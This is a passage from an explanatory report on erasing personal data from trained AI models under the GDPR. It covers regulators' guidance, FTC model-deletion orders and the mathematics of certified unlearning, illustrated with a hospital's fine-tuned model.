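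The draft would let AI developers benefit from that ruling provided that their activity resembles a search engine's in relevant respects, they collect the sensitive data only incidentally, they cannot reliably tell in advance what they are collecting, and they take measures to stop the data from spreading. If sensitive data still appear in an output, the company must act immediately, for example by strengthening its filters or restricting certain prompts. Unlearning is something to consider "in the longer term" because, according to the EDPB, nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model with present techniques.

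The hospital cannot use this narrow concession, because the draft excludes public bodies and any organisation that trains on its own data, and 10,000 medical letters are not an incidental find. The draft may also change, since the EDPB took comments on it until 30 October 2026. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would go further and create an explicit legal basis for such leftover sensitive data if developers have strong safeguards, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*.

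A second law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, has criticised the comparison with search engines. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), published on its blog Privacy World, argues that the court could be flexible because a search engine can verifiably undo the harm to one person on request. On this view, a model's developer can only filter outputs while the data stay in the weights, so a filter shows the company's effort without reducing the interference with anyone's rights.

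Blocking a model's outputs helps a patient whose diagnosis no longer appears on a doctor's screen, and removing a search result is also a form of hiding. But a search engine points to a page that somebody else publishes, and the person can still pursue the publisher. The hospital holds the data that it is filtering, so the patient has nobody else to turn to. A filter also doesn't stop somebody who has the model's weights, such as one of the hospital's technicians.

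### The man who had murdered nobody

One challenge to blocking concerns a false answer rather than a leaked document. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. He had done none of this, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data-protection authority on his behalf.

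The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, not on the right to erasure. That principle requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen.

By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb did not think this resolved the problem. Its statement *AI hallucinations* (2025), published with the complaint, recalls an earlier dispute over a public figure's date of birth, in which OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb argues that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shares, so a company cannot hide a false statement from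 users and keep processing it.

The GDPR counts storage as processing, so noyb has the stronger legal argument. A hospital that locked a wrong diagnosis in a drawer would still have to correct it. But it is unclear whether OpenAI was storing the story about Holmen at all. The murders never happened, so no newspaper had reported them. The model may have stored some facts about his family and generated the rest as it answered, based on the general pattern of crime reports. If so, the training data contains no false document to remove, and a model retrained without any pages about Holmen might generate another false crime story about him.

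noyb's own requests reflect the problem. The complaint asks for fine-tuning, but the statement warns that nobody can be sure the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Fine-tuning can make false answers rarer, which may satisfy the duty of accuracy. It is a doubtful means of erasure, since knowledge that a model has merely stopped showing often comes back. And retraining, which would erase a memorised letter, offers no guarantee against an invention.

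### Changing the weights where that is proportionate

Two months before the Hamburg paper appeared, the DSK, the conference of Germany's federal and regional data-protection regulators, including Hamburg's, published *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024). The DSK advised that suppressing unwanted outputs does not generally amount to erasure under Article 17, because the data behind the output could remain available to the model in a form that relates to a person. A filter can still help to protect someone's rights, but in the DSK's view erasure must make it permanently impossible to restore the link to the person.

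In June 2025 the DSK said that developers designing AI systems should leave enough time between telling people their data has been collected and starting to train for people to object while deletion is still easy. If two models perform well enough, developers should prefer the one they can retrain faster. Removal is easier still with some simple models, such as support vector machines, which classify cases using a few training examples kept among their parameters, where an operator can find and remove them. For other models the DSK mentions unlearning and fine-tuning without the data in question, but tells developers to check whether the technique is effective in the particular case. It does not explain how to check.

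The French authority, the CNIL, has given the most detailed advice on what to do when a request arrives. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), first issued in February 2025, recognises two main techniques, retraining and filtering. Retraining is more effective because it removes the data from the model itself. A controller may use filters instead only if retraining would be disproportionate and it demonstrates that the filters are robust. Robust here means that nobody can get around them, which would rule out many filters if read literally.

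The CNIL lets a controller collect requests and handle them together in a periodic retraining, instead of retraining for each one. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond, and allows two more for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person about the extension. A hospital that retrained every quarter could therefore stay within the three-month maximum, using a filter until the new version was ready. It would also have to supply that version to everyone using the model and, if necessary, require them by contract to stop using the old one.

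For output filters, the CNIL prefers a general rule, such as a program that detects and replaces any personal name, to a blacklist of people who have asked for erasure. A blacklist is itself a sensitive document. It can also expose the people on it, because a user who gets answers about everyone else but none about one name can infer something about that person.

According to the CNIL, whether a controller must retrain a model depends on how sensitive the data are, how disclosure would affect the person, and how much money, computing and energy retraining would take. In one of its examples, a politician asks the developer of a large language model to remove all trace of them, although the model correctly describes their public functions. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In the other example, a customer discovers that an insurer's model, trained on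 real claims, reveals the settlement they received. The controller must in principle offer a solution.

The hospital resembles the insurer. Its data are more sensitive, and the cost of retraining is probably modest, because it only has to repeat the fine-tuning and can start from the same general-purpose model as before. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the model has nine billion weights and the letters average 1,000 tokens, one pass through them requires about

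$$6 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times (10^{4} \times 10^{3}) \approx 5 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, which a single modern AI chip can perform in under an hour. Testing the new model before doctors rely on it will probably cost more than training it. The argument from expense is strong for a company whose training run occupied thousands of chips for months, and hospitals should not borrow it.

The patient has a further advantage because they withdrew consent. The CNIL's explanation of why erasure from a model is not absolute mainly concerns people who object to processing, and the GDPR lets a controller answer an objection with compelling reasons to continue. Article 17 does not allow the hospital to use such reasons against a withdrawal of consent, although it could still rely on one of the listed exceptions or on another legal basis.

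Regulators appear to disagree about whether a developer can plead technical impossibility. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported. Nine months later, the CNIL said in a press release, *AI and GDPR* (2025), that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request. The two statements are compatible if the task force meant that a company may not build a system that breaks the law and then excuse itself by saying the system cannot be fixed, while the CNIL was describing how far each right extends.

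The CNIL also leaves some gaps that a developer could exploit. A controller can retrain a model only if it still has the training data, but a controller that cannot identify the people in the data has no duty to keep the data for future requests. It can therefore discard the data and lose the ability to retrain. Someone who wants erasure may also have to supply prompts that make the model reveal information about them. People can do this with a public chatbot, but patients cannot query a model that only doctors may use. The hospital would have to query it for them, which fits the CNIL's advice that developers keep a set of test prompts for this purpose. The CNIL does warn that a request a developer may refuse today could become binding as unlearning improves.

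### How far the EDPB endorses unlearning

The EDPB's 2024 Opinion refers to unlearning twice, and a developer could easily read too much into either passage. Paragraph 102 suggests that companies let people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the result, so that the companies can assess "relevant unlearning techniques". Paragraph 107 mentions techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

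Both passages belong to a list of voluntary safeguards. A company that relies on its legitimate interests to process data must show that people's rights do not outweigh those interests, and extra safeguards can help it meet that test. The EDPB warns against confusing these safeguards with measures that the law requires anyway. So the Opinion neither obliges the hospital to use unlearning nor accepts unlearning as a form of erasure. The patient's claim depends on the distinction between removal and suppression, which paragraph 107 does not make.

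The EDPB comes closer to setting a standard in its 2026 draft on web scraping. It writes that unlearning may provide an alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms can one day "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model". Heuristic methods cannot meet that condition. Certified methods might, but no European authority has yet decided whether proving that a model is close to a retrained one would be enough.

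### Deleting the model

Destroying the model avoids these questions about what is in the weights. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has used this remedy since 2019. That year it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms or equations derived from that data.

The order that made the remedy well known concerned Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photographs. According to the FTC, the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, and used images from the app to develop face-recognition technology for business customers. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photographs and videos of users who had left, and the face embeddings (lists of numbers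 describing a face) of users who had not agreed to their creation. It also had to delete "Affected Work Product", the order's term for any models or algorithms the company had developed wholly or partly with biometric information from the app's users.

The FTC used nearly the same definition a year later against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The company's Kurbo app offered weight-loss advice to children as young as eight and had collected their data without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part from it.

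The FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, extended the remedy to a company whose main offence was how it used face recognition. Rite Aid had used the technology in its shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused customers whom the system had wrongly matched. The FTC banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and tell third parties that had received the images to do the same. In January 2025 the FTC finalised a similar order outside AI, which requires the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete, with some exceptions, its historical location data and the products it had developed from them.

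These definitions depend on what data went into a model. The words "in whole or in part" cover a model if any of the tainted data was used to make it, even if no attack could recover a photograph from it. An American company therefore can't escape such an order by proving that its model no longer retains the data. In Europe, a company that proves its model is anonymous takes it outside the GDPR, and the EDPB accepts that the unlawful training should then not affect the lawfulness of operating the model.

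The American rule exists to deprive wrongdoers of their gains. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that owed much of its value to improperly obtained data. If a company can keep the model after deleting the data, it has a reason to collect data improperly. Deleting a model is also easier to verify than unlearning, though an inspector still has to look for copies.

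The three settlements are limited as precedents. The companies agreed to the terms, so no court had to decide after a contested trial whether the FTC could impose them. None of the cases involved a large general-purpose language model with millions of innocent users. Deleting such a model would cost far more, and the tainted data might be a tiny fraction of its training data.

European authorities have a similar power but must use it proportionately. Under paragraphs 114 to 116 of the Opinion, an authority that finds unlawful training can impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order the controller to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, the authority may order the controller to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. It should consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data,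 and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the controller could fix the problem with a less drastic measure, and the EDPB gives retraining as an example.

The hospital could therefore expect to keep a model of some kind. Under the GDPR, a patient's withdrawal of consent does not make the earlier training unlawful, and one letter in 10,000 is a weak reason to destroy a tool that doctors use for other patients. Deletion would be much easier to justify if the hospital had trained on all 10,000 letters without any legal basis, or if it refused to retrain although it could do so cheaply.

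Deletion is also the only one of the three remedies certain to remove the ability to recognise the disease in strangers, because it removes the whole model. The order must cover every saved version and every copy the hospital gave to others. Even then, the ability may soon return. The general-purpose model the hospital started from may already contain information about the disease from textbooks, and nothing prevents the hospital from fine-tuning that model again on the other 9,999 letters.

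## What certified unlearning promises

An organisation that cannot afford to retrain its model after every erasure request can instead use a certified procedure to alter the existing one. The two numbers in the certificate, epsilon and delta, limit how much the altered model may differ from a retrained one.

### The definition

The most direct version, which Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, adopt, compares the altered model with an ordinary retrained one. An unlearning procedure $U$ meets the standard for a training procedure $A$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

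$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r) \in S] + \delta$$

and, with the two exchanged,

$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S] + \delta.$$

As before, $D$ is the full training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $A(D_r)$ the retrained model. $U$ takes the trained model, the data and the request, and outputs an altered model. $S$ can be any collection of models, such as all those that name the patient's disease when a user asks about the patient. Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities to $e^\varepsilon$, which is 1 at epsilon 0 and about 2.7 at epsilon 1. Delta allows a small additional difference between them.

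Suppose one retrained model in a thousand would name the disease by guessing, and delta is one in 100,000. At epsilon 1, the probability that the unlearned model names it is at most about 2.7 in a thousand. At epsilon 5, the limit is about 148 in a thousand.

Delta has to be tiny because the definition allows a procedure to fail completely with probability delta. A procedure that retrained properly but returned the old model, with the letter still in it, once in every 100,000 runs would satisfy the definition with delta at one in 100,000.

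The second inequality prevents a less obvious leak. Given the patient's age and symptoms, a retrained model might suggest the right disease in 30 per cent of runs from general medical knowledge alone. If the unlearned model never suggested it, the omission would be a clue to what the hospital had removed. Together, the two inequalities require the unlearned model to be about as likely as the retrained one to suggest the disease.

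Because the definition covers every set $S$, nobody has to guess which kind of leak to look for. It also covers every forget set, so it protects the patient with the rare disease as fully as anyone else who asks for erasure, whereas a test that averaged over patients could miss a leak about that patient.

All these probabilities describe a random procedure. In Mu and Klabjan's version, the data stay fixed and the only randomness comes from the algorithms, which sample training examples at random and add noise to the weights. The hospital ends up with a single set of weights, which could have come from retraining, a certified procedure or an uncertified one, just as a six can come from a fair die or a loaded one. An inspector therefore cannot confirm a certificate by examining the finished model. The inspector has to check the proof and then establish that the hospital ran the procedure it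 covers. The only evidence of that may be records that the hospital could have forged.

The inequalities come from differential privacy, the technique of adding noise during training that European regulators count in a model's favour. Differential privacy requires that, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probabilities of training producing a model in any given set stay within the same bounds. A hospital that had trained its model this way could leave it unchanged when one patient asked for erasure, because that patient's letter had made so little difference to it. Certified unlearning is less demanding. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, describe it as differential privacy that treats the forget set as private and everything else as public. Until a patient asks for erasure, the model may depend on their letter without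 limit.

### What an observer could work out

A value of epsilon is easier to judge when the certificate is described as a guessing game. *Gaussian certified unlearning in high dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026) presents the certificate as a statistical test in which an adversary receives a model and has to decide whether it came from unlearning or retraining.

Suppose that a coin toss settles which of the two models the adversary gets, and that delta is zero. Before looking, the adversary gives both answers odds of one to one. The definition ensures that no model is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as probable under one answer as under the other, so looking at the model can shift the odds to $e^{\varepsilon}$ to one at most. The best possible guess is therefore right with probability

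$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Pandey and colleagues' formula also gives a limit for a more cautious adversary, who accepts only a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a retrained model for an unlearned one.

| Epsilon | Best guess at even odds | Unlearned models recognised, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | at most 5.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | at most 13.6% |
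| 5 | 99.3% | at most 99.4% |

At epsilon 0.1 the adversary does barely better than someone who never looks at the model. At epsilon 1 the adversary has a real advantage but is still often wrong, and at epsilon 5 the certificate allows the adversary to be almost certain.

These are upper limits on how well an adversary could do, even one with unlimited computing power who has read all the other letters. Real attackers usually do worse. A model with an epsilon of 5 may leak nothing at all, but the proof gives the patient little reason to think so.

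Pandey and colleagues also relax the guarantee in their own work, so that it holds for most of the datasets that could have arisen rather than all. This makes the mathematics easier, but it could leave an unusual patient unprotected, because that patient's presence may be what makes a dataset one of the exceptions.

### When fifty patients leave

The guarantee from differentially private training weakens with each further deletion. Suppose a hospital trained its model with an epsilon of 0.1 per record. After one patient leaves, the probabilities for the existing model and a retrained one differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$. After a second patient leaves, the limit is $e^{0.1} \times e^{0.1} = e^{0.2}$, and after 50 it is $e^{5}$, or about 148. An adversary's best guess can then be right up to 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent after one deletion.

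Delta grows even faster. Koloskova and colleagues use a standard result in which $k$ deletions turn $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ into $(k\varepsilon,\ k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta)$. If delta was one in 100,000 for a single letter, the formula gives about 7 in 100 for 50 letters, which is too large an allowance for complete failure to protect a medical record.

The hospital could aim for a total epsilon of 1 by training at 0.02 per record, but it would have to add much more noise. It would also have to decide before training how many patients might ever leave, as Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Making AI Forget You*. The guarantee applies per record, not per patient, so one patient with 50 letters uses up as much of it as 50 patients with one letter each.

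An experiment by Koloskova and colleagues shows how much accuracy differentially private training can lose. They trained part of an image classifier to sort pictures into 100 categories, then compared ways of removing some of the pictures. With differentially private training, the classifier never exceeded 20 per cent accuracy within 50 passes through the data, even at an epsilon of 50, which is too high for the guarantee to mean anything. Their own unlearning method, which alters the model after the request arrives, reached 60 per cent accuracy in 32 passes at an epsilon of 1, only two passes fewer than retraining needed to reach the same accuracy.

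In theory, too, a procedure that acts after a deletion request can delete more records than differentially private learning can. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, found that differentially private learning in general guarantees the deletion of only about $n/\sqrt{d}$ records, ignoring constants, where $n$ is the number of training records and $d$ the number of weights. Their unlearning algorithm can guarantee more, which established that differential privacy and certified unlearning are different standards.

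### Which model to compare with

Researchers agree on the general form of the guarantee but have disagreed about what the unlearned model should resemble and what the adversary can see.

Ginart and colleagues took up unlearning after UK Biobank emailed one of them to say that some participants wanted researchers to stop using their data. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, and researchers had already trained thousands of models on the collection. Ginart and colleagues aimed for exact unlearning and achieved it for k-means clustering, a simple method of sorting records into groups.

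In an appendix they suggested an approximate version, which limits the ratio of the probabilities in one direction only. The deletion procedure cannot be much more likely than retraining to produce any given set of models, but it might never produce some models that retraining would. This stops a model from reciting the letter but still allows the telltale omission described above. In 2020 Guo and colleagues gave algorithms for two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression, with a guarantee they called certified removal. Certified removal limits the ratio in both directions and, like Ginart and colleagues' definition, compares the result with the ordinary retrained model.

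Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, extended the guarantee to long sequences of requests to delete or add data. Their basic guarantee covers only the models an organisation releases, so the hospital could keep a working copy of the weights and add noise to it each time it released a model. They call unlearning "perfect" when everything the organisation saves would pass the same test, and they found that the weaker, basic guarantee allows more efficient algorithms.

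A hospital could not rely on the weaker guarantee to satisfy the GDPR. The working copy on its server might still contain the patient's diagnosis, and the EDPB's test includes extraction by someone with direct access to the weights.

The definition that Sekhari and colleagues introduced in 2021 changes the reference. In the notation of Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, who adopt it, the unlearned model no longer has to resemble $A(D_r)$. It has to resemble

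$$U(\varnothing, A(D_r), T(D_r)),$$

which is what the hospital would get if it retrained without the letter and then ran the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. $T$ stands for whatever statistics about the data the procedure needs.

This step matters when training involves no randomness. Some simple models always end up with the same weights when trained on the same data. If $S$ contains only those weights, the retrained model lies in $S$ with probability 1. An unlearned model with random noise in its weights has practically no chance of matching them exactly, so no finite epsilon would satisfy the definition, however small the noise. Running the procedure on the retrained model adds noise to its weights too, which makes the two models comparable.

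Mu and Klabjan consider this guarantee weaker because it ensures that models from which the developer has unlearned different records resemble one another, but not that any of them resembles a normally retrained model. Pandey and colleagues observe that a procedure that outputs pure noise achieves perfect certification even though it is useless. This extreme case supports Mu and Klabjan's view, since the procedure passes under Sekhari and colleagues' definition only because the reference is also pure noise, and would fail if compared with an ordinary retrained model.

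The patient loses little from this change, because the reference model is still produced without the letter, and a model close to it can reveal little that only the letter contained. The change matters more to the doctors. The certificate no longer implies that their model is as good as a retrained one, so the hospital has to test the model's accuracy separately.

All these definitions apply to one released model at a time, but an adversary may have two. For example, a technician who kept a copy of last year's model could compare it with this year's to look for what has changed. Neel and colleagues note that standard deletion guarantees do not cover this case. But their own procedure adds fresh noise each time, so the models released before and after a deletion, taken together, satisfy differential privacy with epsilon and delta doubled.

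Erasure is also harder to guarantee when people decide whether to leave by looking at the model. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, showed that such requests make the records depend on one another, so even retraining from scratch may fail to protect a deleted record. Suppose the hospital's model reveals that the patient's disease is hereditary, and six relatives who are also patients therefore ask for erasure. The hospital retrains without the family. Their absence from the remaining data is a consequence of the patient's letter, and an adversary might be able to detect it. According to *Forget Unlearning*, protecting deleted records against such requests requires protecting the remaining records as well.

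### Noise that depends on who remains

Certified procedures usually add random noise to make the two models hard to tell apart, but too much noise ruins a model. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) argue that many procedures add more noise than the definition requires. These procedures follow differential privacy in making the noise proportional to the global sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing a given number of records could change the result in any possible dataset.

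Unlearning compares two models that share the same retain set, so Heinzler and colleagues hold that set fixed. They define the retain sensitivity as

$$\mathrm{RS}(D_r) = \max_{|Z| \le m} \lVert f(D_r \cup Z) - f(D_r) \rVert,$$

where $f$ is the result before the procedure adds noise, and $Z$ is any group of up to $m$ records that might have been there as well. It can never exceed the global sensitivity.

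One of their examples, the median, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the median age of its patients and can assume only that ages lie between 0 and 120. In the worst possible dataset, about half the patients are newborn and half are 120, and one more patient can move the median by 60 years. But the hospital's real patients are of all ages, and if the two in the middle are four days apart in age, one more patient moves the median by at most about two days.

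The usual formula for noise drawn from a normal distribution sets its standard deviation at

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

which at epsilon 1 and delta one in 100,000 is 4.8 times the sensitivity. Using the global sensitivity, the hospital would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 290 years. With the retain sensitivity, about ten days is enough.

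This shortcut doesn't work for differential privacy, because an amount of noise that depends on the data can itself reveal which dataset the hospital used. In unlearning, both the procedure and the imagined retraining start from the same 9,999 letters and can calculate the same amount of noise from them, so the amount reveals nothing about the deleted letter.

Using retain sensitivity also gives a stronger guarantee for large deletion requests. If the retain sensitivity is only a tenth of the global sensitivity for the hospital's data, then 50 deletions from a model that already has suitable noise for an epsilon of 0.1 per record lead to an epsilon of 0.5 instead of 5, and the adversary's best guess is right 62 per cent of the time instead of 99. The improvement depends heavily on the data. When Heinzler and colleagues calculated both sensitivities for a statistic of several real networks,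 the retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude smaller for a migration network but hardly smaller for a network of Bitcoin users. They leave open how to calculate retain sensitivity efficiently for a large model.

Heinzler and colleagues' mathematics seems right, and it shows how little the certificate was meant to do. They point out that noise of this kind does not necessarily protect the people who remain in the data. The hospital would be using the records of the 9,999 remaining patients to decide how much noise to add to hide the one it removed.

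### A certificate is not a finding of anonymity

A perfectly certified model can still disclose the patient's diagnosis. Suppose the patient's sister is also among the 10,000, and her letter gives the patient's name and disease under family history. The hospital deletes the patient's letter and retrains on the rest, which is unlearning with epsilon and delta both zero. The new model may have memorised the sister's letter. If somebody can extract the diagnosis from the model, it still contains the patient's personal data, and the hospital has not finished erasing that data.

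The hospital could solve this by replacing the sister's letter with a version that omits the sentence, but it would have to find the sentence first. The legal duty applies to information about a person wherever it occurs, including in other people's files, but a certificate covers only the records on a list.

Ginart and colleagues gave a more extreme example of deletion without privacy. A program that outputs its entire dataset in plain text can still support deletion, because on request it can remove one record and output the rest. In the hospital's case, such a program would publish the other 9,999 medical letters, and the certificate of deletion would still be valid.

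A result can also pass the legal test but fail to qualify for a certificate. Suppose the hospital publishes only the average length of stay of its 10,000 patients, which is 6.214 days. Without the patient it would have been 6.213. The public can learn nothing about the patient from this figure, and any regulator would presumably accept it as anonymous. Yet the hospital calculated it without any randomness, so the result 6.214 has probability 1 with the patient included and 0 without, and no finite epsilon can bound the ratio between those probabilities. To qualify for a certificate, the hospital would have to recalculate the average without the patient or add noise to it.

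The same could be true of a language model if training on the letter had shifted its weights slightly but nobody could extract anything about the patient. The two tests differ here because the certificate must hold even against somebody who knows every other patient's length of stay and can work out the missing one from the average. Under the law, only the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use count.

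A certificate with a small epsilon would still help the hospital with the EDPB's comparison of results obtained with and without the patient's record. If the reference is an ordinary retrained model, the certificate settles that comparison for every possible conclusion, which no list of test prompts could do. But it does so only for patients who have asked for their records to be erased, whereas the legal test of anonymity covers everyone in the training set. That test also has no numerical threshold, so the hospital cannot look up the epsilon it needs.

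### Formal versions of the right to be forgotten

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, try to define the right itself, covering everything an organisation stores and not only its models. They propose that deletion should leave no trace. Their definition compares the real world, in which the patient gives the hospital a letter and later has it deleted, with an ideal world in which the patient never contacts the hospital. The hospital complies if its memory, together with everything that everyone else has seen of it, has almost exactly the same probability distribution in both worlds. The permitted difference is negligible, so an epsilon of 1 would be far too large.

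This rule covers much more than a certificate for a model does. If the hospital stores files next to one another, a gap on the disk could show that a file is missing and how long it was, so the hospital must arrange its storage differently. The hospital also may not pass the letter to anyone else, because it could not then return the world to the state it would be in if the patient had never sent the letter. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version for organisations that share data but forward deletion requests to the recipients, as the GDPR requires.

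In some ways the rule is stricter than the law. The EDPB expects organisations to keep a record of erasure requests for their back-ups, but under the rule that record would itself be a trace, because in the ideal world the patient never made a request. Garg and colleagues also required the removal of information derived from the data, which they thought went beyond the GDPR. The EDPB's 2024 Opinion on AI models has since narrowed that difference.

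The rule does not help with the sister's letter. To make their definition workable, Garg and colleagues assume that the person who asks for deletion has told nobody else what the data contained, so the hospital cannot get it from anyone else. They also assume that the organisation is honest, since a dishonest one could keep a secret copy. They state that their definitions should not be treated as equivalent to existing law.

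In 2023 Aloni Cohen and colleagues objected that leaving no trace is too restrictive for services such as social networks, where people post things for others to see. Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets an organisation use a person's data freely until the person asks for deletion, and restricts what it may do after that. In the hospital's case, a doctor may have read the patient's diagnosis on the screen a month before the request. This would be a failure to delete under the strict rule of Garg and colleagues, but not under deletion-as-control. The GDPR is closer to deletion-as-control on this point, because under Article 7 withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

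## How certified methods work and how far they reach

A certified method has to produce a model that is provably close to a retrained one, and it is only worth using if it takes less computation than retraining. The most reliable way to do both is to prepare for deletions before training begins.

### Retraining only the part that saw the letter

In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The system answers a question by combining all the models' answers. *SoK* (2026), an overview of unlearning research, presents SISA as the representative method of exact unlearning.

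A hospital could divide its 10,000 letters into ten shards of 1,000 and fine-tune a separate copy of its general-purpose model on each. If the patient's letter is in the seventh shard, the hospital retrains only the seventh copy, because the other nine were not trained on the letter. It can save more time by cutting each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time, and keeping a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each. If the letter was in the last of five slices, retraining can start from the fourth checkpoint. Epsilon and delta are both zero when measured against a system retrained in the same ten shards.

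With more shards, each deletion takes less computation, but the hospital has more models to train, store and run for every question. Accuracy also falls because each model learns from less data. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, add that the models grow less alike as the number of shards grows, which makes their combined answer worse. Rare diseases are a particular problem because, if only one letter mentions a disease, only one of the ten models has learned from it, and the other nine may outvote it even before anyone asks for erasure.

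Sharding saves less retraining when many people ask for erasure at once. If 50 patients from random shards do so, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is about $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. The hospital would almost certainly have to retrain all ten copies, though it could start some from later checkpoints.

A developer also has to choose SISA before training, because, as *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out, sharding doesn't help with a model that is already trained and deployed. Some researchers shard only the adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. This would suit a hospital better than ten full copies, but Al Mahmud and colleagues report that one such method, built for recommendation systems, generalises poorly and needs a lot of memory.

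### Stepping to the new optimum

A second family of methods starts from one finished model and estimates where training would have ended without the deleted data. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the weights. For a convex model, such as logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, the landscape is a single bowl. Training ends at the bottom, where the slope is zero. Deleting a letter changes the bowl's shape slightly, so the old weights now lie a little way up its side.

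Newton's method estimates the way to the new bottom by dividing the slope by the curvature:

$$\tilde{w} = w^* - H^{-1}\,\nabla L(D_r, w^*).$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the trained weights and $\nabla L(D_r, w^*)$ for the slope of the loss on the retain set. $H$, the Hessian, is a table showing how the slope for each weight changes as any weight changes.

A model might have only one weight, the average length of a hospital stay. Training finds it by minimising half the sum of the squared differences between the weight and each patient's stay. The average for all 10,000 patients is 6.214 days, and the patient to be removed stayed for 16. Without that patient, the slope at the old average is $16 - 6.214 = 9.786$, and the curvature is 9,999, one for each remaining patient. The step therefore lowers the weight by $9.786/9{,}999$, or about 0.001, to 6.213, which is exactly the average for the remaining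 patients.

The step is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature varies, so the step ends slightly off the new minimum. An observer who had the remaining data could calculate the slope at the model's weights and find that it was not zero, whereas retraining would make it zero. To hide this leftover slope, Chuan Guo and colleagues, who introduced certified removal in 2020, added a random term to the training loss, which gives every model they train a small random slope of its own. According to *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), they scale this term to an upper bound on the leftover slope. Many later methods add the noise directly to the weights instead.

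A Newton step can work even for an organisation that has discarded its training data and so cannot retrain. Basaran and colleagues estimate the Hessian from a substitute dataset with similar statistics, and add more noise the less the substitute resembles the original. The organisation still needs the records it is deleting, because it calculates the slope from them. It usually also has to estimate how much the two datasets differ without having the original, and Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee.

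Language models don't meet the assumptions behind these proofs. Their loss landscape has many valleys and ridges, and near a ridge the formula can point uphill. In 2024, Binchi Zhang and colleagues extended the method to small neural networks by adding a constant to the curvature, which makes the landscape behave locally like a bowl. Size is also an obstacle because the Hessian of a model with nine billion weights has about $8 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers avoid writing it out by calculating only its effect on particular directions, but this requires repeated passes through the data and introduces errors that the proof must also cover.

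### How much noise a small error needs

Suppose a proof shows that the unlearned weights are at most 0.01 away from the retrained ones, measured as a straight-line distance across all the weights together. With epsilon at 0.5 and delta at 0.00001, the usual formula for normally distributed noise gives a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{0.01}{0.5}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{0.00001}} \approx 0.02 \times 4.84 \approx 0.097.$$

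The proof limits how far apart the two models can be but not the direction in which they differ, so the hospital has to add noise of this size to every weight. The total distance the noise moves the model grows with the square root of the number of weights, even though the difference it has to hide stays the same.

| Number of weights | Total length of the noise | Multiple of the difference it hides |
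|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 43 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 11 million | 320 | 32,000 |
| 9 billion | 9,200 | 920,000 |

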